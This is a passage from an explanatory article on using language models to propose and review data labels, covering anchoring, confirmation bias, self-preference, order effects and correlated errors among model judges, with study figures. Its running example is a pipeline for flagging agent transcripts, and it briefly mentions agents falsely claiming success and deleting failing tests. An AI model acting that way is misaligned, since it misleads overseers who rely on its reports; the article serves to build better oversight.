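1. The model reads the categories in groups of things that often occur together, such as objects found on a street, and lists the ones it sees. Xie and colleagues found that similar groups gave much higher precision than random ones, perhaps because the categories in a group compete with one another.
2. The model answers a yes-or-no question about each candidate. There are nearly twenty times fewer candidates than categories, so this takes only a few questions per picture.

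Some false tags come from ambiguous category names, so GPT-4o clarifies the names before the check. It adds each category's broader type, lists similar-looking categories that don't count, and writes a fuller description.

These results are for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, averaged over categories. Computing time is relative to listing everything at once.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Computing time |
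|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole list at once | 67.59 | 93.81 | 78.57 | 1 |
| Yes-or-no question for every category | 77.11 | 90.28 | 83.18 | 13.8 |
| TagLLM | 85.25 | 87.34 | 86.28 | 1.3 |

As in the transcript example, precision rises a lot and recall falls somewhat, because the check can only remove tags. The check does not account for all of the improvement, since TagLLM also changes how the model lists candidates. But a plain version that follows the original list with yes-or-no questions still had a higher F1 than yes-or-no questions alone on nearly every category. The same model proposes and checks the tags, so the benefit must come from asking in two ways that lead to different mistakes.

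The better tags also produced a better image classifier. A classifier trained on TagLLM's tags scored 82.66 in mean average precision, a measure of how well it ranks true tags above false ones, compared with 78.80 for one trained on tags from the whole-list prompt and 83.26 for one trained on human tags.

### Self-review and review by a different model

Xie and colleagues used one model in both roles. *AI Annotation Orchestration* (Ahtisham, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared that arrangement with review by a different model. The task was to label each of 1,881 utterances from 30 online maths tutoring sessions as one of eleven teaching moves, such as giving a hint, correcting an error or giving praise.

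Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 each used a codebook with definitions and examples to label the utterances. In self-review, each model then checked its own labels against the codebook and kept or revised them. When a different model reviewed a label, it received the utterance, the codebook, the label and the first model's reason for it. The study covered all six pairings of one model as proposer and another as reviewer.

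Average kappa against the gold labels was 0.32 without review, 0.64 after self-review and 0.44 after review by another model. The gains were largest for moves whose label depends on the tutor's intent. For example, "What next?" can be a prompt, a probe of the student's thinking or part of a longer sequence of guidance. Before review, kappa was often below 0.20 for prompting, probing and restating a student's idea, while it was above 0.60 for praise and emotional support. Larger gains where kappa started low fit the arithmetic above, since a reviewer has more to correct where more labels are wrong.

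The effect of review depended on which models were paired and which one reviewed. Gemini's review of Claude's labels often raised agreement, especially for explanations and probing. Agreement often fell when Claude or GPT-5 reviewed Gemini's labels. Ahtisham and colleagues give conflicting accounts of Claude's review of GPT-5's labels. They report in one place that it lowered scores on several moves, and in another that it consistently raised scores on moves that require reasoning. They suggest that some reviewers are stricter than others and overcorrect.

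There are several reasons to doubt the doubling of kappa. The most serious is that Gemini helped make the gold labels. One of the researchers and Gemini each labelled all the transcripts, and wherever they agreed, their label became the gold label without further checks. For the 501 utterances on which they disagreed, another person chose between the two labels without knowing which came from the model, and chose Gemini's about 53% of the time. The final gold labels therefore match Gemini's on about 88% of utterances and the researcher's on about 86%. If Gemini and the researcher made the same mistake, a reviewer's correction of it would count as an error.

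Ahtisham and colleagues acknowledge the risk but see no evidence of bias, because Gemini did not substantially outperform the other models. But Gemini had the highest average kappa after self-review, at 0.77 compared with 0.73 for GPT-5. The lead is small, and GPT-5 had no part in the gold labels, so bias towards Gemini can't explain the whole gain from self-review. It could explain some of the differences between pairs, including why Gemini looked like a good reviewer of Claude's labels and why changes to Gemini's own labels often lowered agreement.

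The models' average kappa of 0.32 before review also seems oddly low, even though the average gives rare moves as much weight as common ones. By comparison, Gemini agreed with the researcher on 73% of utterances while helping to build the gold labels, using a prompt with the same kind of definitions and examples. If the models' first pass went unusually badly, part of the gain from self-review only made up for that. The study didn't have a model label each utterance twice from scratch, so it can't separate the effect of reviewing a label from the effect of a second attempt.

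Some of the averages are also inconsistent. If the mean after self-review was 0.64, and Gemini and GPT-5 averaged 0.77 and 0.73, Claude's average must have been about 0.42, but the paper reports averages above 0.60 for all three models.

The comparison between models is also uneven. Claude 3 Sonnet came out in March 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so some pairs may have done badly only because an older model was reviewing a newer one. The age gap alone wouldn't explain why self-review did better on average, because each model did a third of the reviewing in both conditions. The data covered 30 sessions in a single subject, so some of the rarer moves probably had few examples, and the ranking of pairs could easily change on other data.

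A developer could reasonably try self-review first, since it needs no second model. They could then test each pairing on gold labels that none of the models helped to make. The study is too weak to show that self-review is better in general, especially since models can favour their own output.

### Reviewing answers instead of labels

Review by a different model gave a clearer gain in *The Fellowship of the LLMs* (Arif, Farid and colleagues, 2025), but there the reviewer commented on answers. To build preference data, Arif and colleagues tested pairs of models in which one wrote an answer and the other gave feedback on it. When Meta's Llama wrote and Google's Gemma reviewed, the resulting answers won 71.8% of comparisons with those of Llama alone and 73.8% of comparisons with those of Gemma alone.

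The pair beat each of its members overall, but in more than a quarter of the comparisons it did not win, so feedback did not reliably improve an answer. The judge was a language model, GPT-4o, which Arif and colleagues had picked after finding it the most consistent across their datasets. A consistent judge may still be biased, for example toward longer answers. Better answers also do not make the preference labels more accurate. If both answers to a prompt improve, the difference between them may even become harder to judge.

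### When the reviewer cannot do the task

The reviewers discussed so far had tasks that models can do moderately well, but judging research ideas is much harder for them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked 19 models to predict which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was right on 60% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. None of the other models was clearly better than chance, and the lowest scored about 41%. Baig and colleagues estimate human researchers' accuracy at 77%.

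If Fable 5 reviewed labels that were 77% accurate and overrode them whenever it disagreed, the resulting labels would be 60% accurate. Suppose it is right 60% of the time whether the existing label is right or wrong. Then c is 60%, s is 40%, and the formula gives a change of 0.23 × 0.60 − 0.77 × 0.40, a loss of 17 points. A reviewer that guessed at random would lower accuracy by 27 points.

Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field produced the human labels by scoring 135 model-written proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal. They scored alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussions, a researcher's preferences matched those of others only 53% of the time. After discussion, the figure rose to 68% for preferences the researcher felt strongly confident about. The benchmark keeps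 only confident preferences with a gap of at least two points between the scores, which leaves 92 pairs.

With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. The human figure is also an estimate. For many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues combined scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The gap between people and models is probably real, but its size is unclear.

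The models' mistakes were partly systematic. Swapping the order of the two proposals shifted a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. The question that had prompted a proposal also influenced the models too much. When both proposals came from the same question, 42% of the models' justifications relied on how well the proposals answered it, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy on the 18 pairs that shared a question rose by 17 points.

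Fable 5 was right on 69% of the other 74 pairs. If that figure comes from the same set-up as its overall 60%, the model chose the experts' favourite on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs, well below chance. A reviewer like that does more damage than one that guesses at random, because it consistently applies the wrong criterion and so pushes many labels in the same direction.

A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. Fable 5 did improve with more reasoning, from 48% at its lowest setting to 60% at its highest. But it was the only model that improved both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time, so more reasoning would not necessarily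 help the other models.

Models do much better on research judgment when they can test their ideas. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems. The model under test designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them and reported the results, and the model then decided what to try next. The best human attempt needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

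*TasteVal* doesn't contradict the poor scores on *TASTE*, because it used a newer model and a different task. In *TasteVal*, the model could see the bad result of a bad idea and respond to it, whereas the model in *TASTE* had only the text of the proposals to judge from. For the transcripts, a developer can give the reviewer something to check by including the full test log or letting it rerun the tests. A reviewer that sees only the agent's closing message can't verify whether the tests passed.

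## What biases a reviewer?

A reviewer's verdict should depend only on the item and the guidelines, but it also shifts with the label already on the item, the stated author of that label and the order of the options. Hiding the label and its author reduces the bias, but it can also deprive the reviewer of useful information, such as a proposer's reasons.

### Anchoring on an earlier label

Anchoring happens when an earlier label or score pulls a later judgment toward it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it by spinning a wheel of fortune that stopped at either 10 or 65, then asking people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People estimated 25% after seeing a 10 and 45% after seeing a 65, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

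Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, looked for the same effect in eight language models. The models scored 20 fixed answers from 0 to 5, five each from summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Every model scored every answer under three prompts:

- The first gave no information about earlier rounds.
- The second added that the answer was a revision.
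- The third added that it was a revision, the number of the attempt and an earlier score.

The earlier score was a random number below 4, the threshold for accepting an answer. It was unrelated to the answer's quality, but the prompt presented it as real. The experiment used four settings for randomness and attempted 100 calls for each combination, or 192,000 in total, of which 185,271 returned a usable score.

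Seven of the eight models gave lower scores under the third prompt than under the first. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. Claude's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14. Scores fell least on code review, by an average of 0.05 points, compared with about 0.3 for the other tasks.

For GPT-4.1, whether the prompt included a low earlier score sometimes mattered more than the score's value. One piece of creative writing averaged 5.00 under the first prompt, 4.80 under the second and 4.36 under the third, and changing the earlier score from 1.0 to 3.9 made almost no difference. For a summary, the value did matter. The third prompt adds the attempt number as well as the earlier score, so the score may not account for all of the drop from 4.80 to 4.36.

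Another experiment in the same paper is closer to label review. It used 441 messages from a company's compliance system, each with a human label of compliant, drifting or prohibited. A small model had labelled 219 of them correctly and 222 incorrectly. GPT-4.1 then labelled the messages again.

For the 222 errors, the researchers compared prompts with and without the original wrong label. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.62% of the errors when the prompt omitted that label and 11.26% when the prompt included it. For the other 219 messages, the researchers picked one of the two wrong labels at random and presented it as the earlier label. GPT-4.1 had labelled 167 of these messages correctly without an earlier label in the prompt. When the wrong label was added, it switched to that label on 17 of the 167 (10.18%).

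Without seeing an earlier label, GPT-4.1 was right on 48 of the 222 messages and 167 of the 219. Its total was 215 of 441, or 48.8%, compared with 49.7% for the original labels. Relabelling from scratch avoided the anchoring but did not improve the labels, because GPT-4.1 was no better at this task than the small model.

The results with a label shown can't be added up in the same way. In a real review, GPT-4.1 would have seen the correct original labels on the 219 messages, and anchoring might have stopped it from changing some of those labels to wrong ones. Anchoring makes a reviewer correct fewer wrong labels but probably also replace fewer correct ones, so it does the most harm when many of the existing labels are wrong.

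### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tried two changes to the prompt. One told GPT-4.1 to reason step by step before answering, and the other told it to disregard earlier results. The table shows how each worked on the compliance messages.

| Added instruction | Errors corrected, no label in view | Errors corrected, wrong label in view | Accuracy on the other 219, no label in view | Accuracy on the other 219, wrong label in view |
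|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 11.3% | 76.3% | 68.5% |
| Reason step by step | 36.9% | 22.5% | 68.0% | 62.6% |
| Disregard earlier results | 29.7% | 22.5% | 74.4% | 74.4% |

Step-by-step reasoning led to more corrections, but showing the reviewer a wrong label still reduced their number by more than a third. On the 219 messages, GPT-4.1 switched to the wrong label in 20 of the 149 cases it had previously got right, or 13.4%. One likely reason is that the model sees the earlier label while writing its reasoning, so the steps can end up supporting that label.

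The warning worked better on these messages. It cut the switches to 7 of 163, and overall accuracy on the 219 didn't fall, though the margin of error is about five points either way. The corrections still fell from 29.7% to 22.5%.

On a scoring task, the warning did not stop an earlier low score from reducing GPT-4.1's rating of a summary. The rating fell by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, 0.63 with step-by-step reasoning and 0.46 with the warning. With the warning, the rating no longer followed the value of the earlier score, but it still dropped whenever there was one. Perhaps a warning can stop a model from copying a particular label or number, but the model still rates the answer as if it had already failed once. This evidence is limited to one model, one summary and one set of messages, so a developer would have to test a warning on the task at hand.

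### Confirmation bias in reviewers with tools

In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether someone else's conclusion can sway a reviewer that is able to run code or query a database. Four models judged whether AI agents had completed their tasks, with access to the full record of each agent's work and tools for inspecting the result. Each judge assessed every case three times without a note and three times with one. The note said that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict to the judge's own.

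The note overturned about 26% of correct verdicts. The share ranged from 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on software repairs to 77% for Qwen3-235B on database tasks, though the 77% is based on only 47 cases. Even a remark from someone who admitted having "only skimmed" the work overturned about 8%.

In one case, an agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there and that the agent had followed the instructions, but it failed the agent and wrote that it deferred to the expert. Brown and colleagues used a panel of models to classify such reversals. In between two thirds and three quarters of the reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge found the right answer and then overruled itself. The other judges more often invented a reason or stopped looking too early.

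The Claude judges' correct verdicts were overturned slightly more often in runs where the judges took more steps to investigate. Harder cases may take more steps, so this doesn't show that investigating more made the judges worse.

The wording of the note mattered a lot. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read records of failed tasks and marked which of seven or nine kinds of error each contained. When told in a note that all of them were present, the model marked 46–65% of the kinds it had previously left unmarked, compared with 22–24% when asked in a note to check for them. Claims attributed to a domain expert had about twice the effect of claims attributed to an earlier language-model judge, though the judge's claims still had a large effect.

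False reports of failure also did more damage than false reports of success on four of the five datasets. That is a problem for the transcript example, where every flag is a claim that an agent did something wrong. The reviewer in the last section rejected 80% of the wrong flags, and a prompt that presents each flag as an established finding could lower that share.

The simplest remedy was a line telling the judge that any earlier verdict might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this cut the share of correct verdicts overturned because of the note from 18% to 5%, but it also cut the share of wrong verdicts corrected because of the note from 30% to 12%.

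Losing those corrections matters because about a third of all corrections came from better investigation. In one of these, an agent claimed that a film was on a director's published list of favourites, but the website blocked the judge's access. Without the note, the judge treated the claim as plausible, but with the note it found an archived copy of the list, which didn't include the film.

The experiment makes trusting an earlier verdict look worse than it usually would be. Because the note always contradicted the judge, it was right only when the judge was wrong, which was about a quarter of the time. Earlier labels in a working pipeline should be right more often than that.

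### Self-preference

Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own output, or that of related models, more than quality warrants. It is hard to measure because a good model's answers are often better. Let δ be the true difference in quality between the judge's answer and a rival's, and b the judge's bias towards its own. The judge picks its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, so a high win rate can come from either δ or b.

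To measure a model's bias towards its own answers, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, take the win rate the model gives those answers and subtract the win rate a panel of three other models gives them. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama 3.1 70B 52.3% of the time, but the panel preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen had, if anything, underrated itself. A comparison with Llama's judgments alone would have made Qwen look biased, because Llama preferred Qwen's answers only 50.0% of the time.

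On this measure, small models looked far more biased than large ones. The measured bias was 41.7 points for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. Some of the difference may come from poor judgment rather than bias. A judge that picks at random gives its own answers a win rate of 50%, so if they deserve to win only 10% of the time, it will appear to have a bias of 40 points. The panel is also imperfect. It agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 comparisons.

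Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers of similar quality instead. Two models scored 20 other models' answers to 100 prompts, and the researchers paired answers whose scores differed by no more than 0.25 on a ten-point scale. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that included its own answer, once in each order, and the researchers counted how often it picked its own answer both times. As a baseline, they chose one answer in advance from pairs of other models' answers and counted how often the judge picked it both times.

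LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%. Altogether, eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three showed no clear preference. These results depend on whether the two scoring models correctly judged answers to be equal in quality. If they overrated Claude's answers, for example, Claude would seem more biased against its own answers than it was.

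Both papers also tested remedies. Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same style, which reduced the gap for Llama 3.1 8B from 18.7 to 7.2 points. This takes an extra call for each answer, and the rewrite could change the content. Yang and colleagues had the judge compare the answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then used the majority verdict. This reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% among the models that had a marked bias.

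A bare label such as "honest" has no writing style for a model to recognise. In a similar situation, studied by Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then all ten scored every set without knowing which model had chosen it. Seven of them gave their own sets higher scores on average. Kimi K2.6 favoured its own by the widest margin, 1.09 points on a seven-point scale, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's sets among the best.

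After the researchers adjusted for set quality and judge strictness, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, the average advantage was 0.003 points. With those two judges included, some self-preference appears in a simple statistical model, but not in one that lets the bias vary between judges. Self-preference is therefore probably a smaller problem for a reviewer that sees only labels than for one that also reads the proposers' explanations.

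### Stated authorship

Telling a judge who produced something can create a bias. Chae and colleagues took sets that a judge had scored about equally and described each one either as "your own selection" or as the work of another language model. The same sets scored 0.43 points higher when the prompt called them the judge's own, whether or not that was true. All ten judges favoured sets described as their own. Most raised their scores for these sets and lowered them for sets attributed to another model, but GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for the sets attributed to another model.

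The effect was smaller and less uniform for research proposals. Proposals labelled in the prompt as the judge's own scored about 0.2 points higher overall on a ten-point scale. They scored higher for novelty and excitement but slightly lower for feasibility.

A self-review prompt that asks a model to check "your label" could therefore make it too reluctant to change that label. Leaving out the label's author takes no extra work, and the pipeline can still record it elsewhere. He et al. hid authorship when annotators voted on disputed items. The main drawback is that the reviewer can't consider a proposer's track record. If one proposer is known to be much better at a certain category, the pipeline can give its vote more weight there without telling the reviewer.

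### The order of the options

Yang and colleagues' baseline also shows roughly how much the order of two answers matters. A judge that ignored order would pick the pre-selected answer in both orders for about half of the pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so for 42.2% of pairs, which implies that it made the same choice in both orders for about 84%. DeepSeek-R1 did so for 10.5%, which implies the same choice for about 21%. Llama 3.2 3B did so for only 0.7%, which suggests that it chose almost entirely by position. The answers were close in quality, so order had more influence here than it would in easier comparisons.

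Shuffling the options requires no extra calls and prevents any one proposer from always benefiting from its position. It doesn't make individual verdicts more reliable, since the judge may still choose by position. Asking the judge in both orders reveals the unstable verdicts, but it doubles the number of calls and requires a rule for when the two answers differ.

Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026), in *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, put candidate labels in random order and hid their sources from the adjudicator, GPT-5. They needed reference labels for information such as side effects, doses and visit schedules in 23 clinical trial protocols. One person and two language models each extracted the information. GPT-5 then received the full protocol, the instructions and the three candidates. It could choose a candidate or write a new answer,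 and it had to justify its decision and state its confidence.

Two human experts confirmed 35 of the 40 answers in which GPT-5 had the least confidence, and all 24 answers in a random sample. The random sample is small. Even if 12% of the answers were wrong, a sample of 24 would contain no errors about one time in twenty. The experts may also have been anchored, because they were reviewing GPT-5's answers. The study didn't test GPT-5 with the sources named or in a fixed order, so it can't show how much the blinding helped.

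### People who review model suggestions

Putting a person in charge of the final label doesn't remove anchoring. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment on anchoring with 410 crowdworkers. In the main part, workers read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, and chose from 20 labels for themes such as mistrust or the influence of family. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some workers saw no suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's suggestions as a plain list, as a list that named AI as the source, or as highlighted answers on the form.

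Without suggestions, a majority of the five people chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed. With suggestions, the majority chose between 81% and 87%, so naming AI as the source did little to reduce the suggestions' influence. Highlighting the suggestions also raised the share of GPT-4's labels that all five people chose from 8% to 38%. When people see suggestions, high agreement between them is weak evidence that the labels are right, because they may all be following the same suggestion.

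Seeing GPT-4's suggestions changed people's labels enough to affect conclusions drawn from the data. People who worked without suggestions found 4 excerpts in which someone based a vaccination decision on data, while those who saw GPT-4's list found 19. GPT-4 also appeared far more accurate when the researchers measured it against labels it had influenced. Its average F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its own labels had not changed.

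The suggestions didn't save time either. Workers took about 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. Workers reported more confidence in their answers when they had suggestions. The task was subjective and the workers weren't specialists, so experts with clear guidelines might be less swayed by suggestions. By contrast, in Babaeipour and colleagues' study, 13 clinical research coordinators reported finishing at least 40% faster when they corrected a model's draft, probably because searching a long document takes much of the time.

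The safest remedy is to have people label from scratch, at least for the gold labels used to test the models. Ma and colleagues did this for their test videos but not for their training videos. Labelling from scratch takes more human time on tasks where drafts speed up the work.

### Relabelling before comparing

A reviewer can also label the item without seeing the earlier label and compare the two afterwards. In the transcript example, the reviewer would read the 1,838 flagged transcripts without knowing they had been flagged. At the rates from the last section, it would disagree with 48 correct flags and 702 wrong ones. Only those 750 transcripts would need a second look, with both labels shown in random order and their sources hidden. These second looks would add about 3% to the 21,838 readings the pipeline already needs.

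A developer can easily hide the flags from a model reviewer, because the model can read each transcript in a separate call. But human reviewers would soon notice that they were seeing only suspicious transcripts. To keep them from guessing that a transcript had been flagged, the developer would have to mix in unflagged ones and pay for the extra readings.

A reviewer that first gives an independent answer may still abandon it. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked five small models to judge pairs of summaries, each labelled as the work of a language model or of an older kind of program. In most of the tests, both summaries were paraphrases by the same model. The judges first gave a verdict with the labels swapped, then saw the labels corrected. They changed their verdict in 76–85% of cases, although the summaries hadn't changed. Telling them to work through a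 list of criteria made almost no difference.

Making the judges commit to the evidence first worked much better. They wrote notes on each criterion, with quotations, before giving any verdict. They couldn't edit the notes afterwards and had to score from them alone. With this procedure, they changed only 5–22% of their verdicts. It requires several calls in sequence and produces more ties. Ties were appropriate for near-identical summaries, but on other tasks they could leave more items undecided. Tapwal and colleagues tested only summaries and give no margins of error, so the size of the benefit on other tasks is uncertain.

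Blind relabelling also withholds the proposer's reasons during the first reading. If a proposer noticed that the agent had deleted two failing tests, a reviewer that isn't told may miss the deletion and wrongly reject the flag. The second look can recover such cases because it can include the reasons alongside the labels. A developer who doesn't want to wait for a disagreement can tell the reviewer where to look without giving the verdict, for example by asking it to check whether the agent changed any test files. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, asking the judge to check for an error still influenced it, but much less than stating that the error was there.

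## How much do several models add to one?

Several models add less than their number suggests, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. In one test, nine models carried about as much information as two independent ones, and on three of four tasks the best of the nine beat their majority vote. A majority vote still tends to beat the average model in the group, which helps a developer who doesn't know which model is best.

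### The jury theorem

The mathematical case for voting goes back to the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose voters answer a yes-or-no question, each is right with the same probability above one half, and one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is then right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as more voters join. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, a majority of five 84% and a majority of nine 90%.

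These gains depend on the models making independent errors. If nine voters take their answer from the same newspaper, their majority is right as often as the newspaper is. Even models that label separately have learned from much of the same text, and sometimes from one another's output.

### The effective number of votes

For each item, write 1 if a model's label is wrong and 0 if it is right. The correlation r between two models' errors is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. Suppose each of k models has the same error variance σ², and r is the mean correlation over all pairs. The average of their errors then has variance

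(σ²/k) × [1 + (k − 1)r].

For n independent models, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a mean correlation of 0.391 among nine models, which gives an effective number of 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. As the number of models grows, the effective number approaches 1 / 0.391, or about 2.56, so even a thousand models with this correlation would be equivalent to fewer than three independent ones.

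The formula matches variances and doesn't directly give the accuracy of a majority vote. To predict that accuracy, a developer needs to know how often several models err together. The beta-binomial model, a common assumption, lets the chance of error vary between items, so that most voters err on some items and almost none err on others. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested it on juries of repeated votes from one model. Predictions that assumed independence typically missed the jury's accuracy by 7.8 points on one dataset and 9.3 on another, while the beta-binomial predictions missed by 0.8 and 0.4. For one small model, accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five.

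### The transcripts with correlated proposers

The earlier figures for the transcript example assumed that the proposers, each with a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, make mistakes independently. If two proposers each make a mistake with probability a, and their mistakes have correlation r, both make it with probability a² + r × a(1 − a). With r = 0.391, both wrongly flag an honest transcript with probability 0.0025 + 0.391 × 0.0475 = 0.0211. Over 9,000 honest transcripts, that is about 190 joint false alarms instead of 23. Both miss a false claim with probability 0.04 + 0.391 × 0.16 = 0.103, so the recall of the union falls from 96% to about 90%.

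The table compares the merging rules with and without the correlation. The figures for three proposers use the beta-binomial model.

| Rule | False claims caught, independent | False claims caught, correlated | Honest transcripts flagged, independent | Honest transcripts flagged, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One proposer | 800 | 800 | 450 | 450 |
| Union of two | 960 | 897 | 878 | 710 |
| Agreement of two | 640 | 703 | 23 | 190 |
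| Majority of three | 896 | 826 | 65 | 347 |

The correlation makes the two proposers' false alarms overlap, so the union produces fewer wrong flags. It also lets the agreement rule catch more false claims. But it makes agreement much weaker evidence. The agreement rule's precision falls from 97% to 79%, and a majority of three is now only modestly better than one proposer.

Correlated mistakes do the most damage when a pipeline keeps only the items on which both proposers agree. It keeps about 9,284 transcripts, about 292 of them with a wrong label, whereas with independent mistakes it would keep 8,825, about 63 of them with a wrong label. The data set therefore contains more than four times as many wrong labels, though it looks cleaner because the proposers disagree less often.

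### Nine models on four tasks

Kohli tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 items from each of four datasets. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. In two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the model picks the more plausible of two explanations. These three datasets have 100 human labels per item, and the most common one served as the gold label. In the fourth, RewardBench, the model picks the better of two answers to a prompt.

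To predict how well independent voters would perform, Kohli estimated how often each model confused each pair of categories, separately for items with low, medium and high human disagreement. Kohli then simulated each model's vote independently.

| Task | Best single model | Majority of nine | Predicted if independent | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
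| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

Extra models sometimes lowered accuracy. On MNLI, removing any one of six models raised the accuracy of the vote, and removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it by 1.3 points. Gemini was not especially inaccurate, but its errors closely matched those of Claude and GPT-4o, so the three often outvoted the rest by making the same mistake.

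Unanimous labels were also less reliable than they looked. All nine models gave the same label to 319 of the MNLI items, and 90.9% of those labels were right. If nine equally accurate models had made independent errors, their unanimous labels would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. A pipeline that sent only disputed items to people would have accepted 29 wrong labels unchecked.

More complex merging rules recovered little of the shortfall. Dawid-Skene, which assumes independent errors, scored 70.7% on MNLI, below the plain majority, and 89.5% on AlphaNLI, slightly above it. Weighting each model by its accuracy on gold labels gained 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing on the other tasks. A third method set the weights using the correlations. It raised accuracy to 94.1% on RewardBench but lowered it to 86.2% on AlphaNLI, so a developer could not rely on it.

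### Shared mistakes across hundreds of models

Nine models are a small sample, but larger comparisons found a similar pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions and on a task that matched résumés to jobs. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above the random rate is expected because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, but a labelling pipeline also has to deal with tempting wrong answers.

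Models shared more mistakes when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On the smaller leaderboard, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with 5.5 points more agreement on shared errors, compared with 2.2 points for coming from the same company. On the larger leaderboard, company and architecture mattered more.

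Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same link between accuracy and similarity in 130 models. Two good models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the researchers compared observed agreement c_obs with c_exp, the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

similarity = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

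This measure of similarity has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but a value above zero means that the models' mistakes overlap. The researchers sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. Harder questions explained little of the rise, and a few models with an unusual architecture did not clearly break the pattern.

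Part of the trend may come from errors in the answer keys. As models improve, questions with a wrong key make up a larger share of their remaining "mistakes", and good models will all give the same correct answer to those questions. Neither leaderboard comparison shows how large this effect is.

Similar mistakes also matter when one model reviews another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether 39 others had answered questions correctly. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. A reviewer from a different company may therefore still accept many of the proposer's mistakes.

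### A different kind of judge

The models in these comparisons are now old, and nearly all work in much the same way. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested newer models and a different kind of judge in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. A decision model receives a question with a fixed set of answers and returns a probability for each, without writing text. They compared two of these, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with the faster, cheaper models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The judges assessed 5,003 text-criterion pairs from seven benchmarks with human labels.

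For each of seven sets of criteria with graded scales, the researchers took the 12 errors about which Jev was most confident. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on these 84 items, and 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the models' errors were independent of Jev's, the expected rate would be 50.3%, which the researchers estimated by counting how often each model gave the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label. On the Decider's most confident errors, 86.5% of the language models' verdicts repeated the wrong answer, compared with an expected 47.9%.

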